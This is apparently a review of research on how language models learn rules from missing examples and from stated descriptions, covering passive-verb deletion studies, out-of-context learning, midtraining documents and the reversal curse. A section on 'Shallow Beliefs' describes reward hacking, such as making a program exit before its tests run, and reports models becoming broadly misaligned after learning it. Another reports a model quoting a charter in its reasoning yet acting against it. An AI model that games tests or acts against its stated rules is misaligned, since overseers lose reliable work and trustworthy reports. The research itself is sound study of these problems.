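But the edited verbs rarely became as resistant to the passive as the verbs whose ratios they were given. Only "hit" and "resemble" ended up equally resistant, because the resistance of "resemble" unexpectedly fell. Resistance also rose by about the same amount whichever ratio the edit copied, although counting alone predicts a much larger rise for the ratio of "resemble". A likely reason is that the network uses the same weights for many verbs. "Drop" still occurred with people as subjects and cups as objects, like "throw" or "break",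 and those verbs kept their passives.

Every edited verb kept at least one passive sentence, so this experiment tested scarcity rather than complete absence. Leong and Linzen chose this design partly because real learners also hear slips of the tongue and misunderstand some sentences.

### Changing the company a verb keeps

The affectedness hypothesis, which the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed in the 1980s, offers another explanation for why "last" resists the passive. According to this hypothesis, a verb allows the passive if its object undergoes some change. An apple changes when a boy eats it, so "The apple was eaten by the boy" is fine, but when a meeting lasts an hour, the hour doesn't change.

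To test this, Leong and Linzen took active sentences containing ordinary verbs and substituted resistant ones. In one example, a pilot who had "dropped" a bomb into the water instead "lasted it into the water". They replaced either 30 or 70 per cent of a resistant verb's original active sentences with these edited ones, which kept the ratio of actives to passives the same. The resistant verbs' passive drop fell by an average of 1.25 points with the smaller edit and 2.53 with the larger one, compared with less than 0.2 for verbs the edit didn't involve.

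A model's estimate of how acceptable a missing form is depends partly on the other words that appear with the verb. "Cost" and "resemble" consistently became more acceptable in the passive, but "last" did not. That may be because most uses of "last" have no object ("I expect it to last"), and the edit did not change those. Even the larger edit changed only 9 per cent of uses of "last", compared with 37 per cent for "cost" and 46 per cent for "resemble".

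It is less clear that affectedness itself was responsible. A sentence about dropping a bomb differs from one about a meeting in many ways besides what happens to the object, and the edit carried all these differences over to the new verb. The result is equally consistent with the looser hypothesis that a verb starts to behave like ordinary verbs when it appears in their sentences.

### A new verb, seen only in the active

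The cleanest test of absence used an invented verb, which the models could not know from anywhere else. Leong and Linzen had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write short paragraphs containing active sentences, then replaced the original verb with the invented one in some of the paragraphs. The invented verb appeared between 0 and 2,000 times in the training text and never in the passive. To keep the amount of text constant, they included the remaining paragraphs with their original verbs.

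The passive drop grew as the number of active uses increased, as entrenchment predicts.

However, a larger drop can occur without the passive becoming less probable. Leong and Linzen report that scores for sentences with the new verb rose with exposure and, at about 1,000 uses, matched those for the same sentences with real verbs. The gap therefore seems to have widened because the active gained faster than the passive. The earlier deletions are better evidence on this point because they removed nearly all the passive uses of "drop" but very few of the active ones.

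The new verb also provided a second test of affectedness. In some versions of the text it replaced verbs like "murdered" and "robbed", whose objects are strongly affected, and in others verbs like "bordered" and "heard". Leong and Linzen predicted that the verb would be more acceptable in the passive after appearing in the "murdered" type of sentence, which means a smaller passive drop. The models showed a larger drop, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). This contradicts the prediction, but they counted it as support for the hypothesis in the discussion. The version they published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026 contains the same contradiction.

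This result probably isn't evidence for or against an effect of affectedness. Models that had learned the verb from "murdered" sentences were tested on other sentences of that type, and the rest were tested on "bordered" sentences, so the difference could come from the test sentences. The swapped sentences are therefore the only evidence that affectedness matters in these models. The effect of frequency was far stronger (p < 0.001) and doesn't depend on how this comparison is interpreted.

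### Does a competing form count against the missing one?

Leong and Linzen treated all active uses of a verb alike. Under statistical preemption, a learner gives more weight to competing forms. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) tests whether models do the same.

Wang and colleagues used verbs like "laugh", which take no object. English speakers say "Tom made me laugh" and not "Tom laughed me", so according to preemption, each "made me laugh" should be evidence against "laughed me". The researchers trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and their carers. They removed all 99 sentences like "Tom made me laugh" from one version of the text, and 99 other uses of "laugh", such as "he is laughing", from another, so the verb was equally frequent in both. They repeated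 this for "go", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile".

They also measured only the probability of the wrong sentence, not the gap between it and the right one. That gap can grow just because the right sentence has become more probable, which is almost inevitable if one version of the text has more examples of it.

For most of the verbs, removing forms like "made me laugh" made forms like "laughed me" less probable, whereas preemption would have made them more probable. The models apparently used the competing form as evidence for the missing one. Wang and colleagues suggest that verbs like "boil" are responsible, because people say both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". A model that has learned that the two patterns go together will give "laughed me" a higher probability if its training text includes "made me laugh".

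When they removed this pattern for every verb at once, 7,452 sentences in all, the effect was weak but in the direction preemption predicts. They also compared the probabilities of the right and wrong test sentences just before and after a model trained on a sentence like "made me laugh". The two probabilities tended to move together, whereas preemption predicts that they should move apart. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because the two test sentences share their nouns and verb, and other text in the same batch could have moved both.

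Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* They tested 14 existing models on pairs like "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books". For verbs with one dominant alternative, the models gave the unusual form a much lower probability than the usual one. In a model with 7 billion weights, the gap was 2.36 bits per word, compared with 0.91 for equally frequent verbs without such an alternative.

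They then finetuned a small GPT-2 model on 5,000 sentences per condition. Tripling the frequency of the usual form widened the gap by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling that of the unusual form narrowed it by only 0.29. Guo and colleagues see this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, although they concede that pretraining had already favored the usual form.

Both results are based on the difference in probability between two sentences, and Wang and colleagues criticise the study for this reason. A model trained on more sentences like "donated the books to the library" will assign such sentences a higher probability, and the difference will widen even if "donated the library the books" is no less probable than before. Guo and colleagues have shown that the frequency of the competing form affects the choice between the two, but not that it suppresses the missing form. The only experiment here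 that measured the missing form by itself found mostly the reverse.

This is a problem for the argument that a chat in which the user asks for a dose and the assistant recommends a pharmacist is much better evidence than a chat about storage. But a transcript that contains only "Mom made the baby laugh" gives a model little sign of what else the speaker might have said, whereas in the pharmacy chat, the user's question shows that a dose was the expected reply. Wang and colleagues suggest that richer information about the situation might produce preemption in models. Their result doesn't settle the pharmacy example, but it is a reason to test it.

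### Missing constructions that models accept anyway

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", which oddly combine "a" with a plural noun, from the training text. Models trained without a single example still generalised to the construction. They could draw on related phrases that remained, such as "six months is all I need", where a plural also behaves like a single unit.

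*Under the Influence* (2026) reports the same result for a range of other constructions removed from 83 million words of Wikipedia. It also describes a follow-up on 15 grammatical phenomena, which used influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. Removing the most influential of the sentences that the original filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

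Absence from the training text is therefore not enough to make a model reject a phrase. Models accepted "a beautiful five days" even though it was completely missing, while "was dropped by" became less probable when it was merely scarce. Related examples left in the text supported the missing phrase, and they probably also kept "drop" from becoming as resistant to the passive as "last". Removing examples can thus fail to teach a limit when related ones remain.

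It also makes such experiments hard to run, because a filter has to catch every direct example. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used deliberately broad filters, on the view that losing some harmless sentences was better than leaving direct evidence in. Even so, the filters removed only 0.22 per cent of the sentences in one case and 0.067 per cent in another.

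Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, tested how readily models learn grammar from related sentences. They added sentences to the training text instead of removing them. The added sentences put invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, up to 100 times each, and the tests covered seven points of grammar. In one test, the model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". Some models were trained on the correct test sentence. Others were trained on a sentence with the same structure and different words ("wug is painting herself"), or one with a different structure ("wug judges her work").

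Training on the test sentence itself helped. Sentences with the same structure helped for only about half of the seven points, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped. The deletion studies set a different task, so these results don't necessarily conflict with theirs. A model trained without "a beautiful five days" has still learned all the words in it from thousands of other sentences, while Oba and colleagues' model had to work out the properties of a new word from a few dozen examples. Their model was also very small, and of a type that learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next word.

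One of the seven points is close to a case of learning from absence. The models saw an invented verb only without an object, as in "each ethic might wug". With more examples, they came to prefer "many rivers should wug" to "many rivers should wug dogs", although no sentence had stated that the verb couldn't take an object.

But the models may have learned something cruder. In another test, the invented verb took an object, but some training sentences put the verb last, as in "every lion hunts what no prey can wug". The more of these the models read, the worse they did. Oba and colleagues think the models had learned which words come after "wug" without learning that "what" was its object. In the earlier test, the sentences without an object also ended in "wug", so the same shortcut could explain part of the models' success there. Likewise, an assistant trained on chats without doses might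 learn to avoid a number after the phrase "how much ibuprofen" but still give one when the user phrases the question differently.

### Larger models, facts and conduct

All the retrained models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. *Under the Influence* describes itself as the largest controlled study of its kind on grammar, but it used at most 5.6 billion tokens of filtered text, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Results from larger models that nobody has retrained are mixed. Guo and colleagues found that agreement with human judgments of pairs like the "donate" sentences rose steadily with size in one family of models, from 0.52 at 160 million weights to 0.78 at 12 billion. In the earlier passive study, *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, the smallest of OpenAI's four GPT-2 models agreed with people most (0.66), and the largest agreed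 less (0.56). Neither comparison shows what a large model would do if its training text lacked a particular form.

Grammar is also well suited to learning from absence. A model can estimate from thousands of other verbs how often a passive should appear, so a verb without one stands out. Facts seldom have such a baseline. If a text never mentions that a certain bridge has collapsed, the model has no set of near-identical bridges for estimating how often a text would mention a collapse.

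The main difficulty in applying these results to conduct is that the experiments measure relative probability. Leong and Linzen's deletions made the passive at most about 55 times less probable relative to the active, which is a large effect when comparing which of two sentences a model prefers. Suppose a similar edit had the same effect on an assistant that would otherwise give a dose in half its replies to people who ask for one. It would still give a dose in just under 2 per cent of them, or about 18,000 times in a million requests.

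## Finetuning on statements: when a described rule changes behaviour

A developer who wants an assistant to keep a rule usually finds it easier to write the rule down than to edit every example that breaks it. If a model trained on the written rule then follows it, this is called out-of-context learning. Berglund and colleagues ran an early test of this with seven invented chatbots, each described in a sentence. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The researchers finetuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on these descriptions without any example of a chatbot talking. Then they gave the model a question and a chatbot's name and checked whether the reply fitted the description.

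Finetuning on the descriptions hardly ever changed the model's behaviour. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model replied correctly at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before finetuning, and the researchers attributed even that difference to noise in the automatic scoring. Five passes through the data gave a worse result than one.

They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, so that "The Pangolin AI replies in German" also appeared as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no rewording contained an example of the behaviour. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent. Even when they reworded only a tenth of the descriptions and kept the dataset the same size, the model clearly beat the untrained one. They also tried adding demonstrations for three other chatbots whose descriptions were in the data, to give the model evidence that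 descriptions predict behaviour. These demonstrations helped only when the descriptions were also reworded.

### Why rewording helps

A model learns almost nothing more from a sentence it can already recite, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. After enough copies of "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", the model predicts "German" with near certainty after those exact words, but it may have memorized only that string, which doesn't help it predict other wordings. If the training data also includes paraphrases, the model has to predict "Pangolin" after "Want German? Talk to" and "German" after "Pangolin only ever replies in". The simplest change to the weights that achieves both is probably one that links the name to the language whatever the surrounding words. That link can also lead the model to answer in German when somebody asks Pangolin about the weather.

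*Physics of Language Models* (2023) supports this account with models pretrained on synthetic biographies. The models learned to predict the first token of the facts in the biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy. But after finetuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer almost none about the other half, even when each person's biography had appeared 1,350 times in pretraining. The weights stored the facts, but in a form the models could not use to answer questions. When the biographies came in varied wordings, the same finetuning enabled the models to answer questions about the other half.

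The forum post *Some quick follow up experiments to Taken out of context* describes an attempt to extend the rewording method by writing descriptions as reports, poems and advertisements. The new versions raised accuracy on the calling-code task by about 70 percentage points and on the German task from 0 to 20 per cent, but several other tasks did not improve, and adding more rewordings made no difference.

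The post also found a weakness in the original scoring. Many of the replies counted as correct for "Australia" read "The calling code is +61" instead of just "+61". Once a model has written "The calling code is", it has more or less recited the description and can fill in the number from ordinary knowledge. Counting only direct replies halved the accuracy, from 34 per cent to 17. Putting a few examples of other chatbots' direct replies in the prompt recovered most of the loss, so the model could often do the task and had just used another format.

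Unfamiliar tasks were harder. The six new tasks included naming the month of a holiday and replying with a much larger number, and the model improved on two of them. Any chat model already refuses some requests, so a description of the dosing rule should change its behaviour more easily than a description of an invented task.

Berglund and colleagues also tested recalling a description separately from acting on it. Even their smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does when asked in a way they hadn't seen in training. The models were worse at acting on the descriptions, though this improved more with size. A developer who finetunes a small model on the dosing rule should therefore expect it to be able to state the rule well before it follows it.

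### One hop and two

In these tests, the prompt contained the chatbot's name, which linked it directly to the description. Berglund and colleagues call this a one-hop test. Their two-hop tests, such as the question about Latent AI's chatbot, left out the name, and no single document connected the company with the language. The best average score was 9 per cent, from a model with 13 billion weights. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 replied in German to most questions, which is hard to explain unless it had combined the two facts.

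Later work mostly confirms that models are bad at combining newly taught facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed completely to combine two facts from separate finetuning documents unless they could write out the intermediate step. They had some success when the two facts shared a document or appeared in the prompt. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that a model could use a fact as the second step of an inference only if the fact had already been used as a second step, not just a first step, in training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), finetuned models answered one-step questions almost perfectly but did no better than chance on two-step questions about held-out people.

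Language models can still make two-step inferences. Evans remarks that recent models are much better at this than GPT-3 and can combine facts they learned separately in pretraining, as in the question about the Nobel Prize and Taylor Swift. The difficulty seems to arise when facts are added late and in a narrow setting. If one document says that a pharmacy's assistant is named Robin and another says that Robin never gives doses, the model has to combine the two facts to infer that the pharmacy's assistant never gives doses. As a simple precaution, developers can put both facts in every document.

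### A statement against a pattern

Nothing in the data contradicted the descriptions of Pangolin. But a rule usually conflicts with what the model would otherwise do, which is why a developer states it. Meinke and Evans tested descriptions that conflicted with the examples in the training data.

They finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on chats in which the assistant refused every question about an injured body part and answered every question about a broken object. There were 16 body parts and 16 objects. In each run, they left four of each out of the chats, and the data contained only statements about how the assistant handles questions about those eight. For two of the body parts, the statements said that the assistant gives advice, which contradicted the pattern in the chats, and for the other two they said that it refuses. For the objects, the statements also said that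 it gives advice on two and refuses on two.

This balance is an important control because, if every statement had recommended giving advice, a model that had simply become more helpful would have seemed to understand them. The researchers compared the model with one finetuned on the same chats but no statements, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different items left out.

They measured the log-odds of the first word of the reply, log(p(Sure)/p(Sorry)). The effect of the statements about an item is

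effect = s × (log-odds with statements − log-odds without)

where s is +1 if the statements recommend advice and −1 if they recommend refusal. A positive effect means that the model moved in the direction the statements described.

The statements raised the log-odds of "Sure" by an average of 0.58 nats (natural-log units), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.36. This multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or 1.79. The model trained on chats alone typically gave "Sure" a probability of 1 per cent after a question about a body part, or odds of 1 to 99. The statements raise that probability to about 1.8 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.5 per cent. Meinke and Evans write that the probability would go from 1 per cent to 3, but that would take an increase of about 1.12 nats.

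The statements had a real but tiny effect in practice. Just 24 chats were enough to keep the model refusing, despite statements in 200 phrasings. The same shift would look larger in the middle of the scale, where it would raise 50 per cent to 64.

A prohibition corresponds to the reverse case, in which the chats show the assistant answering and the statements say that it declines. The typical probability of "Sure" for an object was 89 per cent, and a shift of 0.58 nats would lower it to 82 per cent. At that rate, a dosing assistant would still answer more than four in five requests. Even this estimate assumes that statements recommending refusal work as well as statements recommending advice, but the published average pools the two.

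### Does a larger model listen more?

Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on statements, and tested this in a second experiment. The training data consisted of short profiles of teachers. In most runs, 80 per cent of the profiles from European countries described men and 80 per cent of those from African countries described women, or the other way round. The models were also trained on statements that nearly all teachers in a country with no profiles, such as Italy, were women. The table gives the effect in nats. The second column of results is for models also trained on true statements about countries that did have profiles, and the last is for models trained on statements that avoided the words "male" and "female".

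| Model | Weights (billions) | Statements | With confirmed statements as well | Without "male" or "female" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 | 13 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.37 |

Across the GPT-3 family, the number of weights grows more than 400-fold, but the effect less than doubles. The effect is smaller in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one. All of these shifts fall far short of what following the statements fully would require. For a country where the profiles suggest 20 per cent women and the statements suggest about 90, that would take a shift of 3.6 nats. A shift of 0.52 would raise the share of women to about 30 per cent, and the largest shift in the table, 1.46, would raise it to about 52.

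Berglund and colleagues found that larger models did clearly better. But the smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt, so part of the improvement reflects greater skill at the tasks rather than a greater tendency to use what was stated in training.

Meinke and Evans tested in several ways whether the models had merely learned to produce "Female" near "Italy" because the two words had appeared together. They asked for teachers from the capital city of a country when the statements had named only the country, and they put each teacher's name before the gender, so that the model had to choose a suitable name first. The effects shrank but mostly survived. The last column of the table shows that the smallest model's effect almost disappears when the key words are removed. Word association could therefore account for most of what that model did, but it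 can't account for what the larger models did.

### Which statements a model absorbs

Statements in training text vary widely in reliability, and a model would predict the rest of the text better if it gave more weight to the reliable ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that finetuning can teach a model to do this without anyone programming it.

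The experiment replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The first stage of finetuning contained questions with answers ("What did xyz do?" "Queen") and definitions linking aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. One tag appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other only on definitions that didn't.

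The second stage contained only accurate definitions of new aliases, and the two groups of definitions differed only in their tag. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, and the training loss was practically the same for both tags. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from a sentence, which is why the researchers call this implicit meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

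The effect was small but statistically significant, and it became noticeable in models with about a billion weights. It appeared only when the person's name came last. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied on them more than on the evidence, and absorbed false definitions with the good tag more readily than true ones with the bad tag. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen, a result that remains unexplained.

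A footnote to the paper describes an experiment closely related to prohibitions, in which the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. When asked who an alias stood for, the model named the defined person more often after "is" than after "is not". This advantage disappeared on questions about attributes, such as where the person had lived. One small experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a "not" in the training text may affect the model's answer to the direct question without affecting conclusions that depend on that answer.

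Berglund and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to named sources. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the data also showed which outlet was right. When one outlet had been right three times out of four, the model gave that outlet's description for 92 per cent of the remaining chatbots. This test only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions were inconclusive.

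A developer could apply this by having the documents that state the dosing rule also state other rules that the chats visibly obey. The confirmed statements in the table above serve this purpose. They increased the effect in every model, though only slightly in the largest. In the medical advice experiment they did not increase it (0.42 nats with them and 0.58 without, a difference well within the margin of error).

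### What a statement adds to later training

A described rule may matter more for what a model learns next than for what it does at once. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) first reversed the Pangolin test. They finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on descriptions of three chatbots, including Pangolin, which replies in German. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked for its name. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, in this case that the model is Pangolin because it replied in German. After one or more German replies, the model named Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time.

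This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model had named Pangolin 49 per cent of the time without seeing any replies. The results for the other two chatbots did not support abduction. The model became less likely to name Axolotl, which uses words beginning with a vowel, after seeing Axolotl's style. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed throughout.

In their second experiment, they trained GPT-4o to talk like Axolotl in seven rounds, each with a higher proportion of words beginning with a vowel. A model first finetuned on descriptions of Axolotl began 50 per cent of its words with a vowel after four rounds, while a model without that finetuning needed all seven. A fairer control would have been finetuned on descriptions of another chatbot, since any finetuning on short answers might change how a model responds to the next round.

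Berglund and colleagues included such a control in a related reinforcement learning experiment. They rewarded a model with up to 1 point for a cheerful film review and 10 more for writing it in German, though nothing in the prompt suggested German. After 500 steps, a model finetuned on descriptions of Pangolin and the other chatbots replied in German 88 per cent of the time. A model finetuned on the same data without the Pangolin descriptions never learned to get the German bonus.

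The small probabilities in the medical experiment could therefore still matter for later training. A probability of 2 per cent is too low for the model to follow a rule reliably, but reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes produces, and it can raise a probability of 2 per cent much faster than one of zero. The description covered only one chatbot, but after the training the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different one.

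### Documents against demonstrations in 2026

The early experiments that set statements against examples used small models and short statements. Developers now train models on much larger sets of documents before finetuning, partly to teach them the reasons behind their rules. Two papers from September 2026 tested how well the effects of this training last when a model is also trained on conflicting examples.

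Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages and can choose the crew favoured by a written charter or the cheapest one. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they finetuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2 per cent) with ones in which the dispatcher took the cheapest crew against the charter.

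This result is less strange than the 2 per cent figure suggests. A demonstration in which both motives lead to the same choice provides no evidence for one over the other. Only the 164 demonstrations could distinguish the motives, and they all pointed the same way. On that reading, a consistent set of examples outweighed the documents, much as 24 chats outweighed the statements about body parts. Ordinary questions didn't reveal the change, which should worry developers. The two models answered questions about the charter equally well and endorsed it about as often.

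Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the finetuning examples never demonstrated. In this test, all the examples followed the charter, but they involved only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model from Google. Some of this gain came from demonstrations in the documents themselves, many of which recounted dispatchers applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced those accounts with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank. They ran most conditions only once, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

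In a second setting, an invented version of Python, compliance with the undemonstrated rules fell during finetuning, which surprised the researchers. Indirect negative evidence may explain the drop. If the example programs contained places where those rules would have applied but the code did something else, the model learned from each one that the rule does not hold. Demonstrations can therefore override a stated rule without openly contradicting it. For the dosing assistant, a rule in the documents is safer if the finetuning chats never raise its subject than if they include situations where the rule should appear but leave it out.

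Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied a statement that permits reward hacking, which means earning the reward in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to reward hack can also behave badly in unrelated ways. Earlier researchers had found that the bad behaviour does not spread in this way if the prompt during training says that the hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny put the same message into about 56,000 synthetic documents and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on them before the reinforcement learning.

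The documents had worked by every direct test. The model spoke well of reward hacking, held to that view in debate, and approved of its own hacks. But once it had learned to hack, it still became broadly misaligned, and more so than models that had never read the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The same message did prevent the broader misalignment when it was in the prompt, so the information was adequate and only its location differed.

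Documents could steer what the model learned next when they didn't have to overcome an existing association. Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views took on those views when they later learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding new associations is much easier than breaking existing ones. Teaching a dosing rule partly means breaking an existing association, because pretraining text contains many questions about medicines followed by doses.

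### Reasoning in training or recall at the time of the answer

Meinke and Evans left open how a statement affects a model's reply. The model may retrieve the memorised statement when it receives the question and apply it without writing it out. Alternatively, training on the statement may directly change the probabilities of the replies, so the model doesn't need to retrieve the statement.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain how the second could happen. If training on "xyz is Cleopatra" changes the weights in roughly the same direction as training on "What did xyz do? Queen", a step that teaches the definition also teaches the answer. They measured this alignment before training on the new definitions, and found that definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions than definitions with the unreliable tag. The meta-learning effect also shrank as they averaged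 each update over more examples, as expected if a known side effect of small-batch training caused it. But overall accuracy fell too, so this result is ambiguous.

They then looked for signs of recall. If the model retrieved a definition and checked its tag before answering, the tag should be detectable in its internal activity at that moment. A linear probe could not detect the tag when the definitions had their normal word order, but could when the alias came before the tag. The negative result counts against the simplest version of recall, but a model might still retrieve only from wherever it stores the reliable definitions, without representing the tag.

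In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for the training account. They trained models on where invented people live and, for a fifth of those people, on a second fact tied to the place. The models then predicted the second fact for everyone else. They did this when the link made sense, such as living in Paris and speaking French, and often when it was arbitrary, such as a link between a country and a programming language.

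To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a network with a single attention layer, in which two matrices, W_O and W_V, turn what the model reads into scores for the answer. Training the two separately produced the inference. Replacing them with one matrix W = W_O W_V^T did not, because gradient descent reaches a different solution, although the single matrix can represent the same ones. With separate matrices, gradient descent tends to reach a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which in effect means a table of people and answers that repeats a few patterns. If everyone with a complete row has both "Paris" and "French", the simplest way to complete a row that has only "Paris" is to add "French", so the update that stores the fact also fills in its consequence.

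The evidence from large models is less consistent than the theory. Huang and colleagues measured where each model ranked the correct answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. A model that could only identify the five candidates of the right type would average rank 2 by guessing among them. All five models tested came close to 0 for real cities and languages. When the languages were shuffled, one averaged 2.1 and another 4.55, so those two had learned little or nothing.

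Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many cases finetuning had added nearly the same vector to the model's internal activity whatever the text was, even a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to pick safe options, the words closest to this vector included "lowering" and "cautious", but also "clarinet". A single vector trained from scratch often worked as well as finetuning. These models learned from examples, not written rules, so the finding applies to the dosing rule only by analogy. If a statement worked this way, it would make the assistant more cautious in general, which might make it less helpful with questions about storing tablets as well as with requests for doses.

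How far a lesson spreads also seems to depend on how the model represented the relevant facts before finetuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gave cities and other subjects arbitrary labels based on facts the model knew, such as "crab" for Paris, and tested whether the model would extend the label to a city like Munich. The better a linear probe could read the relevant fact from the model before finetuning, the more the model extended the label, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92. The probe's success predicted this better than whether the model could state the fact. A model that can say that paracetamol is a medicine may therefore still fail to apply a rule about medicines to it.

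The first experiment by Imran and colleagues also gives evidence of recall. The German replies were in the prompt but not in any training step, so the model must have connected them with Pangolin when it answered. It may not have reasoned in steps, though, because training may have linked the name and the behaviour so closely inside the model that one brings up the other. To distinguish reasoning from association, Imran and colleagues suggest questions that association alone shouldn't answer, such as which chatbot would not have written these replies. The question about Taylor Swift is a clearer case, since training is very unlikely to have already combined those two facts.

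The explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably differs by task. The training account has better support when a single statement slightly shifts a reply. It also fits the small effects that Meinke and Evans measured, which barely grew in models that were far better at reasoning. Combining facts learned in pretraining looks more like recall.

Letting an assistant reason in writing before it replies may help it recall the dosing rule without making it follow the rule. Baines and colleagues tested written reasoning with their dispatcher. After reinforcement learning on voyages where both motives agreed, the model often mentioned the charter's ideas in its reasoning, sometimes quoting phrases word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. They could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or was disregarding them.

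## The reversal curse: why a stated fact may be usable in only one direction

Whether a model can use a statement from its training text also depends on the order of the words. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models often can't. A model trained on "A is B" can often answer questions that start from A, but does no better than chance when a question starts from B.

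### The original experiments

The main experiment used invented people, so that GPT-3 could not know them already. For 30 of them the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, to give the model evidence that such facts can be turned round. The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions as follows:

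| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent score is partly an artefact of the scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zero scores are more informative. A model might have learned the reverse link too weakly to produce the name, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less probable. Other model sizes, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not change the result.

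When the statement was in the prompt, all four sizes of GPT-3 reversed it correctly every time, except that the smallest scored 97 per cent in one direction. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect on reversed questions. After finetuning on the same data, it scored close to zero, although it only had to choose among four names. It always chose names it had been trained to predict, which were those that came after a description.

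Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79 per cent of the time. For the resulting 1,573 pairs they asked the reverse question, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" GPT-4 gave the right answer (Tom Cruise) only 33 per cent of the time, even though they asked each question ten times and counted a single correct answer as a success. This is weaker evidence than the finetuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI may also have trained it not to discuss private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

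### Why the training works in one direction

The model's predictions on one training sentence show the cause. Nothing comes before the name "Daphne Barrington", so the loss there only makes the model more likely to begin a document with that name. The model then predicts "director" from the name, and the film's title from the name and the words between them. It never has to predict "Daphne Barrington" from the title, which is what the reverse question requires.

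In a toy model that keeps a table of scores, where W_AB is the score of token B after token A, the loss on the sequence "A B" is −log p(B | A). Training raises W_AB, as it does the score of any observed token, but W_BA does not appear in the loss, which gives

∂L/∂W_BA = 0

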